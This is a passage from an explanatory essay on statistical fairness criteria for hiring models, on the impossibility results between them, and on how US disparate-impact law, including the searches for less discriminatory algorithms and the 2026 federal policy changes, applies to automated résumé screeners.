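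Fairness toolkits, software packages for testing models, spread the formula widely. By February 2022, developers had downloaded the toolkits in Watkins and colleagues' survey at least 600,000 times. The documentation for one, Audit-AI, described the 0.8 ratio as a legal requirement that the EEOC enforces. Another, Aequitas, applied the same threshold to false positive rates, which the Guidelines do not mention. Microsoft's Fairlearn, the most downloaded, suggested no threshold and called the measure a "selection rate ratio".

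### Error rates

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raised two objections to demographic parity. First, an employer could satisfy it by choosing carefully among A's applicants and carelessly among B's, as long as the percentages matched. This could happen without malice if the trainer had little data about B. Second, demographic parity rules out a perfect screener whenever base rates differ. A screener that selected exactly the qualified applicants would interview 60 people from A and 30 from B. Its ratio would be 0.50, worse than that of the flawed screener in the example.

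Their alternative, equalized odds, compares only people with the same true outcome:

Equalized odds requires a model to make positive predictions at the same rate in groups A and B among people with the same true outcome. If Ŷ is the prediction, *Y* is the true outcome, and *S* is the group, this means P(Ŷ = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *S* = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *S* = B) for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1.

For *y* = 1, this requires equal true positive rates across groups, and for *y* = 0, equal false positive rates. The worked example satisfies both conditions exactly. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates, so that qualified applicants have the same chance of being accepted in either group.

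Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, independently proposed much the same idea and named its violation "disparate mistreatment". They illustrate the differences with six imaginary pedestrians, three men and three women, whom the police may stop on suspicion of carrying a weapon. One classifier ignores sex but stops all three men and only two of the women, with different error rates for the two sexes. Another stops two people of each sex and has equal error rates, but treats a man and a woman with otherwise identical features differently. A model can therefore pass the technical tests for impact and mistreatment while failing the one for treatment, or the reverse.

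Which error matters depends on the decision. In a bail hearing, a false positive may send a harmless person to jail, so Zafar and colleagues would prioritize equal false positive rates. In lending, they would look at false negatives, which deny loans to people who would have repaid.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses "disparate impact" to mean the consequences of unequal error rates. Suppose a court adds six months to the sentence of every defendant whom a risk score labels "high risk". If the label is given to 40% of the people in one group who would not have reoffended, and to 20% of such people in another group, those in the first group serve 1.2 months more on average. The gap equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates, and it exists only because the court punishes people for a high score. Some American probation services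 instead use risk scores to decide who gets help in avoiding further offenses, so a high score may benefit the person who receives it. Chouldechova therefore treats disparate impact as a social and ethical concept that depends on how people use a score.

### Overall accuracy and calibration

A performance gap is a difference between groups in how accurately a model works. Accuracy is equal if

P(Ŷ = *Y* | *S* = A) = P(Ŷ = *Y* | *S* = B).

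Zafar and colleagues classify unequal accuracy as a form of disparate mistreatment. Engineers also use the term "disparate impact" when a technical change, such as compressing a model to save memory, reduces accuracy more for one group than for another.

Accuracy is a poor guide to who loses from a selection process. In the worked example, the screener is more accurate for B, whose members get far fewer interviews. Accuracy equals *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × (1 − FPR), where *p* is the base rate and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The screener correctly classifies 90% of unqualified applicants and 80% of qualified ones, so it is more accurate for B because a larger share of B's applicants are unqualified. Hardt and colleagues remark that equalized odds makes accuracy equally high in all groups, but the example shows that this is not generally true.

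Calibration by group concerns the score, *R*, on which the screener bases its decision. It requires

P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *S* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *S* = B) for every score *r*.

Under calibration, if 70% of group A's applicants with a score of 0.7 are qualified, 70% of group B's applicants with that score should be too. Without calibration, a recruiter would have a reason to read the same score differently depending on the applicant's group, which is the kind of treatment Title VII forbids.

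Predictive parity applies a similar idea to the final decision. It requires the same share of the selected applicants to be qualified in each group:

P(*Y* = 1 | Ŷ = 1, *S* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | Ŷ = 1, *S* = B).

The worked example violates predictive parity, since 92% of the selected applicants from A are qualified but only 77% of those from B are. Its underlying score may still be calibrated. Chouldechova notes that a calibrated score can violate predictive parity at a given threshold, because the scores above the threshold may be distributed differently in each group. If the threshold is 0.7, the selected applicants from A might mostly score above 0.9 and those from B between 0.7 and 0.85. B's selected applicants would then be less likely to be qualified, even if the score were calibrated for both groups.

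### Why the criteria conflict

A public dispute in 2016 brought these conflicts to wide attention. The news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, and the data supported both claims.

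Chouldechova explains why with one equation. True positives make up a share *p* × TPR of a group, and false positives a share (1 − *p*) × FPR. Writing PPV for the share of positive decisions that are correct, the ratio of false to true positives must equal (1 − PPV)/PPV. Rearranging gives

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, the only term on the right that can differ between them is *p*/(1 − *p*), the odds that a member of the group has the outcome. So if their base rates differ, their false positive rates must differ too, unless the model makes no false positives.

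In the worked example, the odds of being qualified are 1.5 in A and 0.43 in B. Suppose the employer wants 92% of the applicants it selects from B to be qualified, as in A, while still selecting 24 of B's 30 qualified applicants. It can then accept only 2 unqualified applicants from B instead of 7. That lowers B's false positive rate to 2.9%, against 10% in A, so equalized odds fails. The number selected from B also falls from 31 to 26, which lowers the selection ratio from 0.60 to 0.50.

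In the Florida COMPAS data that ProPublica published, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If predictions were equally reliable for both groups and true positive rates were equal, these base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also correctly identified a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants, which widened the gap.

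Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score can meet three conditions at once only if both groups have the same base rate or the score predicts perfectly. The conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and that unqualified people do too.

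A short argument shows why. Let *u* be the average score of qualified people and *v* that of unqualified people, the same in both groups. In Kleinberg and colleagues' version of calibration, 70% of the people who score 0.7 are qualified, and likewise for every other score, so each group's average score equals its base rate. Hence

*p*(A) = *p*(A)*u* + (1 − *p*(A))*v* and *p*(B) = *p*(B)*u* + (1 − *p*(B))*v*.

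Subtracting one equation from the other gives

*p*(A) − *p*(B) = (*p*(A) − *p*(B)) × (*u* − *v*).

If the base rates differ, *u* − *v* must be 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every qualified person must score 1 and every unqualified person 0.

Calibrated scores can give equal error rates at a particular threshold, so the common summary of this theorem, that calibration and equal error rates cannot coexist, is too loose. In the worked example, suppose everyone the screener selects from A scores 0.92 and everyone it rejects from A scores 0.25, while the scores for B are 0.77 and 0.09. Apart from rounding, these scores are calibrated, and at a threshold of 0.7 the error rates are equal. The theorem applies to average scores, which differ here, with qualified applicants averaging 0.79 in A and 0.64 in B. If the employer raised the threshold to 0.8, it would select nobody from B.

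Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds. A group's selection rate is *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR. If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups but the base rate *p* differs, the selection rates can match only if TPR equals FPR, which means the screener selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives a general version covering equal score distributions, equal error rates at every threshold, and scores with the same meaning in each group. When base rates differ, any two of these conflict unless the score is perfect or useless. Researchers in educational and employment testing had already found in the 1960s and 1970s that their definitions of fairness could not all hold at once.

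Matsui Smola and Smola also prove that no finite checklist of such criteria can certify a model as fair. Each criterion compares some average between groups, and if the groups' data differ at all, another average will differ. But their argument treats every difference between groups as potential unfairness, including a difference in how often two groups use semicolons in their résumés, even if employers ignore it.

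Some models are still better than others despite the conflicts between criteria. A more accurate screener can reduce the gaps in error rates, and the conflicts are mild when groups have similar base rates. The same arithmetic applies to human recruiters, so replacing the software with a committee would not let an employer satisfy every criterion.

### Predicting the group from the features

Feldman and colleagues connected unequal selection rates with how well someone could guess an applicant's group from the decisions. Suppose a screener selects 52% of group A and 31% of group B, and an observer who sees only these decisions guesses that everyone selected belongs to A and everyone rejected belongs to B. The observer is wrong about the 48% of A whom the screener rejected and the 31% of B whom it selected. The average of these two error rates, called the balanced error rate, is 39.5%. Guessing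 at random gives 50%, so the decisions contain some information about group membership.

Now let *a* and *b* be the selection rates of A and B. The observer's balanced error rate is (1 − *a* + *b*)/2. If the screener fails the four-fifths rule, *b* is at most 0.8*a*, so *a* is at least 1.25*b*. Substituting this gives

balanced error rate ≤ 1/2 − *b*/8.

For *b* = 0.31 the limit is 46.1%, and the actual 39.5% is well below it. Any decision that fails the four-fifths rule therefore lets someone guess the group better than chance, by at least this margin.

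Feldman and colleagues used the result to test data without seeing the employer's algorithm. An auditor tries to predict group membership from the applicants' features. If no possible predictor gets its error down to the limit, no rule based on those features can fail the four-fifths test at that selection rate. If some predictor does, a rule that interviews only the applicants it classifies as members of A would have a disparate impact.

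The employer may not be using that rule, so the test is stricter than necessary for a screener whose decisions can be inspected. It is more useful when nobody yet knows what decisions others will base on the data, as often happens with a representation.

The test is also hard to apply when an employer is very selective. If only 1% of B's applicants succeed, the limit is 49.9%, and an auditor would need a very large sample to distinguish that from the 50% expected from guessing. An auditor may also fail to predict the group because the predictor was too weak. Predictability also doesn't imply unequal errors, since the decisions in the worked example reveal group membership even though equalized odds holds.

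### Which measure comes nearest to the law

Courts start from selection rates. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court compared the proportions of Black and white people who had diplomas or passed the tests, and nobody calculated how often the tests misjudged capable workers. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell find in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* that some tests European courts use for indirect discrimination also match demographic parity. But those courts do not expect exactly equal rates, and they also consider the size of the gap, how many people it affects and how much it harms them.

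Equalized odds compares qualified applicants only with other qualified applicants, so it doesn't count any gap in selection rates that comes from a difference in qualifications. This takes part of the employer's defense for granted, because in a lawsuit the employer would have to show that its definition of "qualified" relates to the job. Error rates can still be useful evidence on that question, but a model that satisfies equalized odds may show enough disparity in selection rates for a plaintiff to begin a case, as in the worked example.

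The four-fifths ratio is close to what courts measure, but it does not define a violation, and Title VII sets no numerical threshold. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) points out that the EEOC has called the ratio "merely a rule of thumb". The EEOC has also said that the ratio may be inappropriate in some circumstances. According to Watkins and colleagues, failing the four-fifths test is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. They describe the test as a tool that regulators with few resources use outside court, and say that judges give more weight to tests of statistical significance.

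The main reason is that the ratio ignores the number of applicants. If an employer interviews 5 of 10 applicants from A and 3 of 10 from B, the ratio is 0.60, as in the worked example, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about two times in three. With 100 applicants in each group, the probability of a gap as large as the one in the example is about 0.003. Conversely, an employer that interviews 52% of 10,000 applicants from A and 45% of 10,000 from B passes the four-fifths test with a ratio of 0.87, although the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Guidelines allow for this by also counting smaller differences as adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant.

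A court must also decide whom to compare. Watkins and colleagues imagine a claim that New York hires too few women as firefighters for Brooklyn. The comparison could be with women in Brooklyn or in the whole city, and courts have rejected some claims because the plaintiffs chose too broad a population. A toolkit avoids this problem only by assuming that the people in the dataset are the right population. If an employer's advertisements discourage women from applying, the selection rates among applicants will not show it.

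The rule's official status is now in doubt. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the EEOC's interpretations of disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Guidelines remained in the Code of Federal Regulations after that opinion, according to the legal commentary website Mondaq. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and that other agencies could continue to apply the Guidelines in their own way. Rescinding the Guidelines would remove the best-known source of the 0.8 threshold but would not change Title VII.

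### When the labels are biased

The example so far assumes that the labels correctly show which applicants are qualified. Suppose instead that 40 of B's applicants could do the job, but the records count only 30 of them as qualified because past managers underrated the other 10. The screener selects 24 of the 30 labeled qualified. It selects 1 of the other 10, the same rate as for everyone else labeled unqualified. Its actual true positive rate in B is therefore 25 out of 40, or 62.5%, compared with 80% in A. An audit based on the recorded labels would still show 80% in both groups. The selection rates would remain 52% in A and 31% in B, because they don't depend on the labels.

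Wachter and colleagues base a classification of fairness criteria on this problem. They call a criterion "bias preserving" if any classifier that perfectly reproduces its labels satisfies it. Equalized odds, equal accuracy and calibration are bias preserving, as are 13 of the 20 criteria they examined from a 2018 review. A screener that copied the biased managers exactly would satisfy all of these criteria. They call criteria that such a classifier might fail, including demographic parity and counterfactual fairness, "bias transforming."

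Faithful prediction can preserve inequality. When the pandemic prevented A-level exams in England in 2020, the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardize grades so that they matched each school's past results. The algorithm worked as intended, but strong students at schools with weak records received lower grades than they deserved, which disproportionately affected poorer students and those from ethnic minorities.

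Wachter and colleagues argue that European law is meant to reduce existing inequality, so developers should not treat past decisions as a neutral standard. They also warn that using a bias-preserving criterion where inequality is known can give claimants initial evidence of discrimination, which the developer must then justify. The warning is sound in practice, but the evidence would be the unequal outcomes, whichever criterion the developer reported.

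The classification also doesn't show whether particular labels are biased, which is the basis on which Zafar and colleagues choose between measures. When past decisions are unreliable, as is often the case in recruitment, they consider selection rates the more appealing measure. When someone can check the truth, for instance by searching a pedestrian for a weapon, they prefer error rates, because equal selection rates could require unjustified decisions. Even labels that seem factual can be biased, as the earlier example of arrests and policing showed.

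Error rates are also harder to measure than selection rates, which can be calculated from the decisions alone. An employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, and a bank does not lend to people who fail its risk assessment just to see whether they repay. Wachter and colleagues conclude that often the only way to verify equalized odds in a working system would be to give positive decisions to some applicants at random.

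Demographic parity can do damage too. Wachter and colleagues describe a bank that equalizes its approval rates by lending to people whose low wages prevent them from repaying. Some of those borrowers go bankrupt, which leaves the disadvantaged group worse off. They prefer conditional demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates among people who share some relevant characteristic *C*:

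P(Ŷ = 1 | *C* = *c*, *S* = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | *C* = *c*, *S* = B) for every *c*.

A bank might compare applicants with similar salaries, and a hospital might compare only applicants with nursing licenses. The result depends heavily on the choice of condition *C*, because salaries can reflect discrimination and a developer can choose whichever condition makes the gap disappear. Wachter and colleagues accept that this choice is political and recommend that developers publish it with the resulting figures, so that affected people can dispute it.

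## When an unequal effect is unlawful

The résumé screener in the worked example selects 52% of group A's applicants and 31% of group B's. Those figures may be enough to start a Title VII lawsuit, but winning it would take more evidence. Judges developed the rules on causation, business necessity and alternatives in cases about diplomas and written tests, and some of those rules fit learned models badly. Since June 2026, the U.S. Justice Department has also argued that the EEOC applied all of these rules too strictly against employers.

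### Which practice caused the gap

A plaintiff has to name a particular employment practice. In *Griggs* that was easy, because Duke Power had a diploma rule and two tests. Hiring with a screener involves more parts, including the job advertisement, the network that turns résumés into vectors, the scoring rule, the threshold, and perhaps a recruiter who reviews the results.

The threshold is easy to examine separately, because anyone with the scores can see whom a different threshold would select. In the earlier example with calibrated scores, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 removed every applicant from B, so a plaintiff could challenge that change by itself. The network and the scoring rule are harder to separate, because a very large number of weights jointly produce each score and the effect of each weight depends on the others. Title VII's exception for inseparable processes seems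 to fit a neural network well, so a plaintiff could probably challenge the network and the scoring rule together.

*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) limits what plaintiffs can prove with statistics. At an Alaskan salmon cannery, the cannery workers were mostly nonwhite and the other employees mostly white, and the Supreme Court held that this did not show that any hiring practice had caused the difference. Selection rates from a screener are better evidence because they compare people who applied for the same job and went through the same software. Even if the employer shows that unequal schooling explains the lower scores in B, the screener can still be the practice that keeps people out, as the diploma rule was in *Griggs*, where unequal schooling also explained the gap.

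When one vendor screens applicants for many employers, a finding of disparate impact can depend on whether positions are pooled or tested separately. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found that no racial group's selection rate fell below four-fifths of the white rate across all positions screened by the vendor pymetrics, but it argues for testing each position separately. Suppose the software selects 120 of 200 applicants from group A and 135 of 300 from group B for warehouse jobs, and 60 of 300 from A and 20 of 200 from B for office jobs. The ratios of B's selection rate to A's are 0.75 and 0.50, so the software fails the four-fifths test for both jobs. When the jobs are pooled, it selects 36% of A and 31% of B, and the ratio of 0.86 passes because more of B's applicants applied for the warehouse jobs, which were easier to get.

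### Business necessity when nobody can explain the score

The employer must then show that the screener is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity. Title VII defines neither phrase. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) describes the three kinds of evidence that the Uniform Guidelines of 1978 recognize. Content validity means the test covers important parts of the job, as a typing test does for a typist. Construct validity means the test measures an identifiable characteristic that the job requires. Criterion-related validity means scores predict, or correlate significantly with, important elements of work behavior.

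An employer that uses a screener built on an embedding can usually offer only criterion-related evidence of the screener's validity, because nobody can say which part of the job a weighted sum of several hundred numbers represents, or name the characteristic it measures. If applicants with higher scores go on to do the job better, the employer can use that as criterion-related evidence even if no one knows why the score predicts performance.

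What the score predicts matters more than how accurately it predicts it. A screener that matches past hiring decisions 95% of the time shows only that software can reproduce recruiters' decisions. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that courts should make a company justify its definition of good performance, since the definition could be so narrow that no other model would qualify.

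The words "for the position in question" also make general-purpose networks harder to justify. Evidence that an embedding helps to predict how much salespeople sell does not show that it helps to predict how well nurses work, so an employer would need evidence about the complete screener in each job. By the Office of Legal Counsel's count, the Guidelines treat 34 items of documentation as essential for a criterion-related study.

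### Many equally good models

Even a well-validated screener can be unlawful if the employer refuses an alternative that would do less harm. In the 1970s, finding an alternative to a written test usually meant designing another test, but a developer can sometimes find an alternative to a learned model by training again.

This is possible because many models can perform a task equally well but make different predictions, which is called model multiplicity. Black and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if their performance on a test dataset differs by at most a small amount ε. Two such models can make the same number of errors but on different people, so their selection rates for each group can differ. The table compares the worked example with a hypothetical alternative.

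| | Original, group A | Original, group B | Alternative, group A | Alternative, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified but rejected | 12 | 6 | 14 | 2 |
| Unqualified but selected | 4 | 7 | 2 | 11 |
| Total selected | 52 | 31 | 48 | 39 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 87% | 84% | 87% |

The original and alternative screeners each make 29 errors among 200 applicants, and the alternative raises the selection ratio from 0.60 to 0.81. However, it selects 93% of B's qualified applicants and only 77% of A's, so it fails equalized odds, which the original satisfied.

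The law is unclear on whether an alternative has to be equally effective. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court said that plaintiffs could win by showing that another test would serve the employer's legitimate interest with less racial effect. *Wards Cove* made this harder by requiring alternatives to be equally effective and took their costs into account. Congress objected, and in 1991 it wrote that the concept of an alternative practice should follow the law "as it existed on June 4, 1989". That was the day before the *Wards Cove* decision, but the Court had not settled by then whether an alternative had to be equally effective.

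Black and colleagues infer from this history that an alternative need not perform identically and may cost somewhat more. Lower courts have still sometimes required "equally effective" or "equally valid" alternatives, while the EEOC has suggested "comparably effective" ones.

### The case for a duty to search

At the third step of a disparate-impact lawsuit, the plaintiff has to identify a less discriminatory alternative. Black and colleagues argue that this makes little sense for models. A rejected applicant usually has neither the data nor the code. The developer already trains and compares many versions to find an accurate one, and could also compare their selection rates across groups.

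One proposal would require an employer to show, as part of proving business necessity, that it made a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives. The employer would need to collect or infer applicants' group membership, measure disparities before and after deployment, look for better models, and record why it stopped looking. The larger the disparity, the more the employer should be willing to spend. A plaintiff could still win by finding a better model that the search had missed.

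The idea has some support in older law. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* that a practice was not necessary if an acceptable alternative would have less racial effect, and several other courts followed. The 1978 Guidelines also expect an employer that validates a test to make a reasonable search for alternatives. But the 1991 amendment requires the plaintiff to demonstrate an alternative. Black and colleagues are recommending that courts and regulators impose a duty that Title VII does not clearly impose now.

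Lenders already do some of this work. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors in the U.S. financial industry. Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair lending law described a dedicated team, and nearly all thought they had to test their models. Reviewers often sort features into green, yellow and red lists by how defensible they are, and red features may not enter a model. The riskiest models, such as those that decide who gets a loan, also go through a disparate impact review. Methods vary widely between firms.

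This activity happens mainly because bank examiners inspect lenders routinely, whether or not anyone has complained. The EEOC relies almost entirely on complaints, so a court ruling that employers must search would probably change hiring less than similar rules changed lending.

The best-documented search took place at Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers. Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor test its model, and the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white applicants. The monitor then tried every possible subset of the model's features and adjusted its training settings. It accepted alternatives whose performance fell within the range of uncertainty around the original's, and found several with smaller disparities. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying the alternative would reduce accuracy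 unacceptably. The process took most of two years, and by then Upstart had changed its model.

Black and colleagues take the case as evidence that less discriminatory models exist and that companies should look for them early. Both conclusions seem right, but the case also shows how much depends on the choice of ε. A model within the margin of error may still be slightly worse, and a small loss of accuracy can be expensive for a lender that makes many loans.

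### The limits of a search

A court cannot identify a less discriminatory model just by comparing results on recorded data. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show this with a rule that selects exactly the qualified people in the employer's development data and everyone who applied after the model went into use. The rule is perfectly accurate on the development data and selects every group at the same rate among the later applicants, but no employer could use it.

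No sharp boundary separates this rule from an ordinary overfitted model, which matches its training examples closely but does badly on new people. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that is "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap. The court must then judge, for instance, whether a complex neural network would keep its advantage over a simple model when new applicants arrive.

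The timing of the evidence complicates that judgment. Suppose two models look the same during development, the employer picks one arbitrarily, and later applications show that the other would have had a smaller gap. If the court uses the later data, it blames the employer for something it could not have known, but if it ignores them, the employer can keep the worse model. Laufer and colleagues suggest using development data to judge past conduct and all the data to decide what the employer should use next, but they leave the tension for courts to resolve.

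Employers often argue that an accurate model must have a gap when base rates differ. Laufer and colleagues calculate how good a model has to be before this is true. They measure its utility as *U* = TPR − λ × FPR, where both rates cover all applicants together and λ is the weight given to false positives. If A has the higher base rate, some rule with no gap and at least the same utility exists exactly when

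*U* ≤ 1 − min[ *n*(A)/*n*(+), λ × *n*(B)/*n*(−) ] × [ *p*(A) − *p*(B) ].

Here *n*(A) and *n*(B) are the sizes of the groups, *n*(+) and *n*(−) are the numbers of qualified and unqualified applicants, and *p* is the base rate. In the worked example with λ = 1, the limit is 1 − (100/110) × 0.3, or 0.73. The screener's utility is 0.80 − 0.10, or 0.70, so a rule with equal selection rates could in principle serve the employer at least as well. If the employer counts every error equally, the screener's utility is just above the limit. Even then, a rule with the same 29 errors could reduce the gap from 21 percentage points to 1.

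However, a developer could build such a rule only if they knew in advance who was qualified. The calculation shows that a better rule can exist, but it doesn't show that anyone could train one.

Computational difficulty is a weaker excuse for failing to find a less discriminatory rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. They also prove that someone with full information about the population could efficiently find a rule as close to the best one as they liked. An employer could therefore reasonably cite computational difficulty for missing a tiny improvement, but not a large one.

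In practice, simple retraining narrows the gap between groups modestly. Laufer and colleagues used the 1994 census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. For each type of model, they trained 10,000 versions by changing the random seed and another 10,000 by changing the sample of training data. They repeatedly drew 100 of these versions, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of people, and tested it on another. The chosen model's gap was 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average for the models considered. Utility rose slightly for random forests, which combine many decision trees, but fell for logistic regression. On a much smaller German credit dataset, the gap did not shrink significantly.

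Depending on the method, the chosen model had the smallest gap on new people in only 30% to 73% of the census trials. A careful employer will therefore often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory than the one it chose. Black and colleagues would let a plaintiff use a rejected model as evidence against the employer. That is fair if the employer knew at the time that the rejected model was less discriminatory, but the model's existence alone is weak evidence.

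*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses the complaint that such a search could go on forever. The employer sets the cost of training another model, *c*, and the value of reducing the gap by one unit, *b*. It may stop when the expected reduction from one more model is no more than *c*/*b*. The employer cannot observe that expected reduction, but the method gives a high-probability upper bound on it, which a court could examine. On public credit and housing datasets, the gain per new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than 10.

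Such a bound covers only more retraining of the same kind. Changing the features, as at Upstart, or the outcome being predicted may reduce the disparity further. Black and colleagues mention tax audit models that became less discriminatory, without any new data, when they predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether there was fraud.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) goes beyond retraining by testing statistically whether any alternative is at least as accurate for both groups. The test assumes that none exists unless there is strong enough evidence otherwise, so scarce data favor the employer.

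### A wrong in itself, or evidence of intent

How much any of this matters depends on whether the law forbids needless barriers in themselves or only treats unequal effects as evidence of hidden motives. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, took the second view in an opinion for the EEOC. It concluded that disparate impact liability should reach only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination", and it called for three "corrections".

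1. An employer needs to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are presumptively job related.
2. The plaintiff must show that the particular practice caused the gap, rather than outside factors or another practice, and must allege facts supporting this from the start of the case.
3. The plaintiff must prove that an available alternative would cause less disparity and be equally effective, including in its cost.

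The Office mainly argues that fear of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race, which the government may not encourage. Its leading example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which a city discarded a promotion test because its results differed by race. It also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision that restricted liability under part of the Voting Rights Act to cases where the circumstances support a strong inference of intentional discrimination.

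The first correction would protect almost any screener whose scores had some plausible connection with the job. It is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a high school graduation requirement. The Office lists such requirements among the practices it presumes to be job related, and Duke Power's belief that diplomas would generally improve its workforce would probably count as "helpful".

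The Office replies that *Griggs* involved at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, given the company's segregated jobs and the timing of its tests. That is a fair reading of the facts, but the Court ruled against the company without relying on it.

The second correction would cause practical problems for applicants, who seldom know how a screener works until a court orders the employer to disclose it. For the third, the Office quotes the *Wards Cove* standard of equal effectiveness, even though Congress defined an alternative by the law as it stood the day before that decision. Model multiplicity could still help plaintiffs under this standard, since some alternatives are equally accurate. But the Office infers a bad motive from an employer's refusal of an alternative that has no disadvantages. This would give companies a reason not to look for alternatives, since a company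 that never looked for one would not have refused one.

Pauline Kim, one of the law professors who proposed the duty to search, and Olatunde Johnson of Columbia Law School published a reply in November. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they argue that the Office misdescribes how the doctrine works and invents a conflict with the Constitution. They write that Title VII does not require racial proportionality and that the Office offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. Former EEOC leaders had raised similar objections on July 1, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). The former leaders added that the doctrine is one of the few legal ways to make employers check automated hiring systems for unjustified barriers.

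The critics have the better argument about the statute, because the disparate impact provision that Congress added in 1991 doesn't mention motive. The constitutional question is less settled. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity might raise serious constitutional questions. Title VII doesn't impose liability for a disparity alone, because the employer can always offer a justification for the practice, but the Court has not ruled on whether this is enough to make the provision constitutional.

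### The law in December 2026

The opinion did not change Title VII or overrule *Griggs*, and it does not bind courts. Private plaintiffs can still sue, as applicants have done against the hiring software company Workday, and state and local agencies can enforce their own discrimination laws. Husch Blackwell advises employers to keep following the established rules. The opinion does not address age discrimination, for which the Supreme Court has recognized disparate impact claims since 2005.

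Federal agencies, however, have largely withdrawn from enforcing disparate impact liability. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, rejected such liability insofar as it creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination from unequal outcomes, as quoted by the Justice Department. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers break down their workforce by race and sex. The agency has used these reports to set priorities and inform investigations. In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records, according to *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026).

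Agencies are also dismantling the 1978 Guidelines piece by piece. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, issued an interim rule that removes them from its hiring regulations but keeps a requirement that employment practices be job related. Besides planning a rule to rescind the Guidelines, the EEOC intended to propose ending their recordkeeping requirements, according to Constangy's *The Big Ten*. DirectEmployers (2026) reported that, as late as June, the White House office that reviews regulations had extended the authority to collect those records. Rescinding the Guidelines would also remove the clearest official statement that employers should search for alternatives.

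Black, Bogen and colleagues report that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Courts have consistently found that the Act itself prohibits disparate impact, so borrowers still have a basis for claims. Housing claims rest on *Inclusive Communities*, which the housing department cannot overturn by changing its rules. The department has changed its position on less discriminatory alternatives before. According to Hays and colleagues, it wrote in 2020 that firms need not accept an alternative with "materially greater costs", and in 2023 that some increase in cost does not disqualify one.

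The withdrawal matters most for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programs that receive federal money, such as schools and police departments. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded the disparate impact provisions in its Title VI regulations. Congress never wrote disparate impact into that statute, and in 2001 the Supreme Court held that private people cannot sue to enforce the disparate impact regulations. If an agency drops them, victims cannot bring an equivalent federal claim themselves.

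Some states have moved the other way. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Under California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, an employer's efforts to test for bias are relevant to its defense. New York City requires annual bias audits of some hiring tools but does not set a maximum gap between groups. New Jersey's attorney general has also advised firms to search for less discriminatory models, according to Laufer and colleagues.

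In European indirect discrimination cases, the employer must prove that less harmful means would not have been enough. Black and colleagues want American employers to bear a similar burden.

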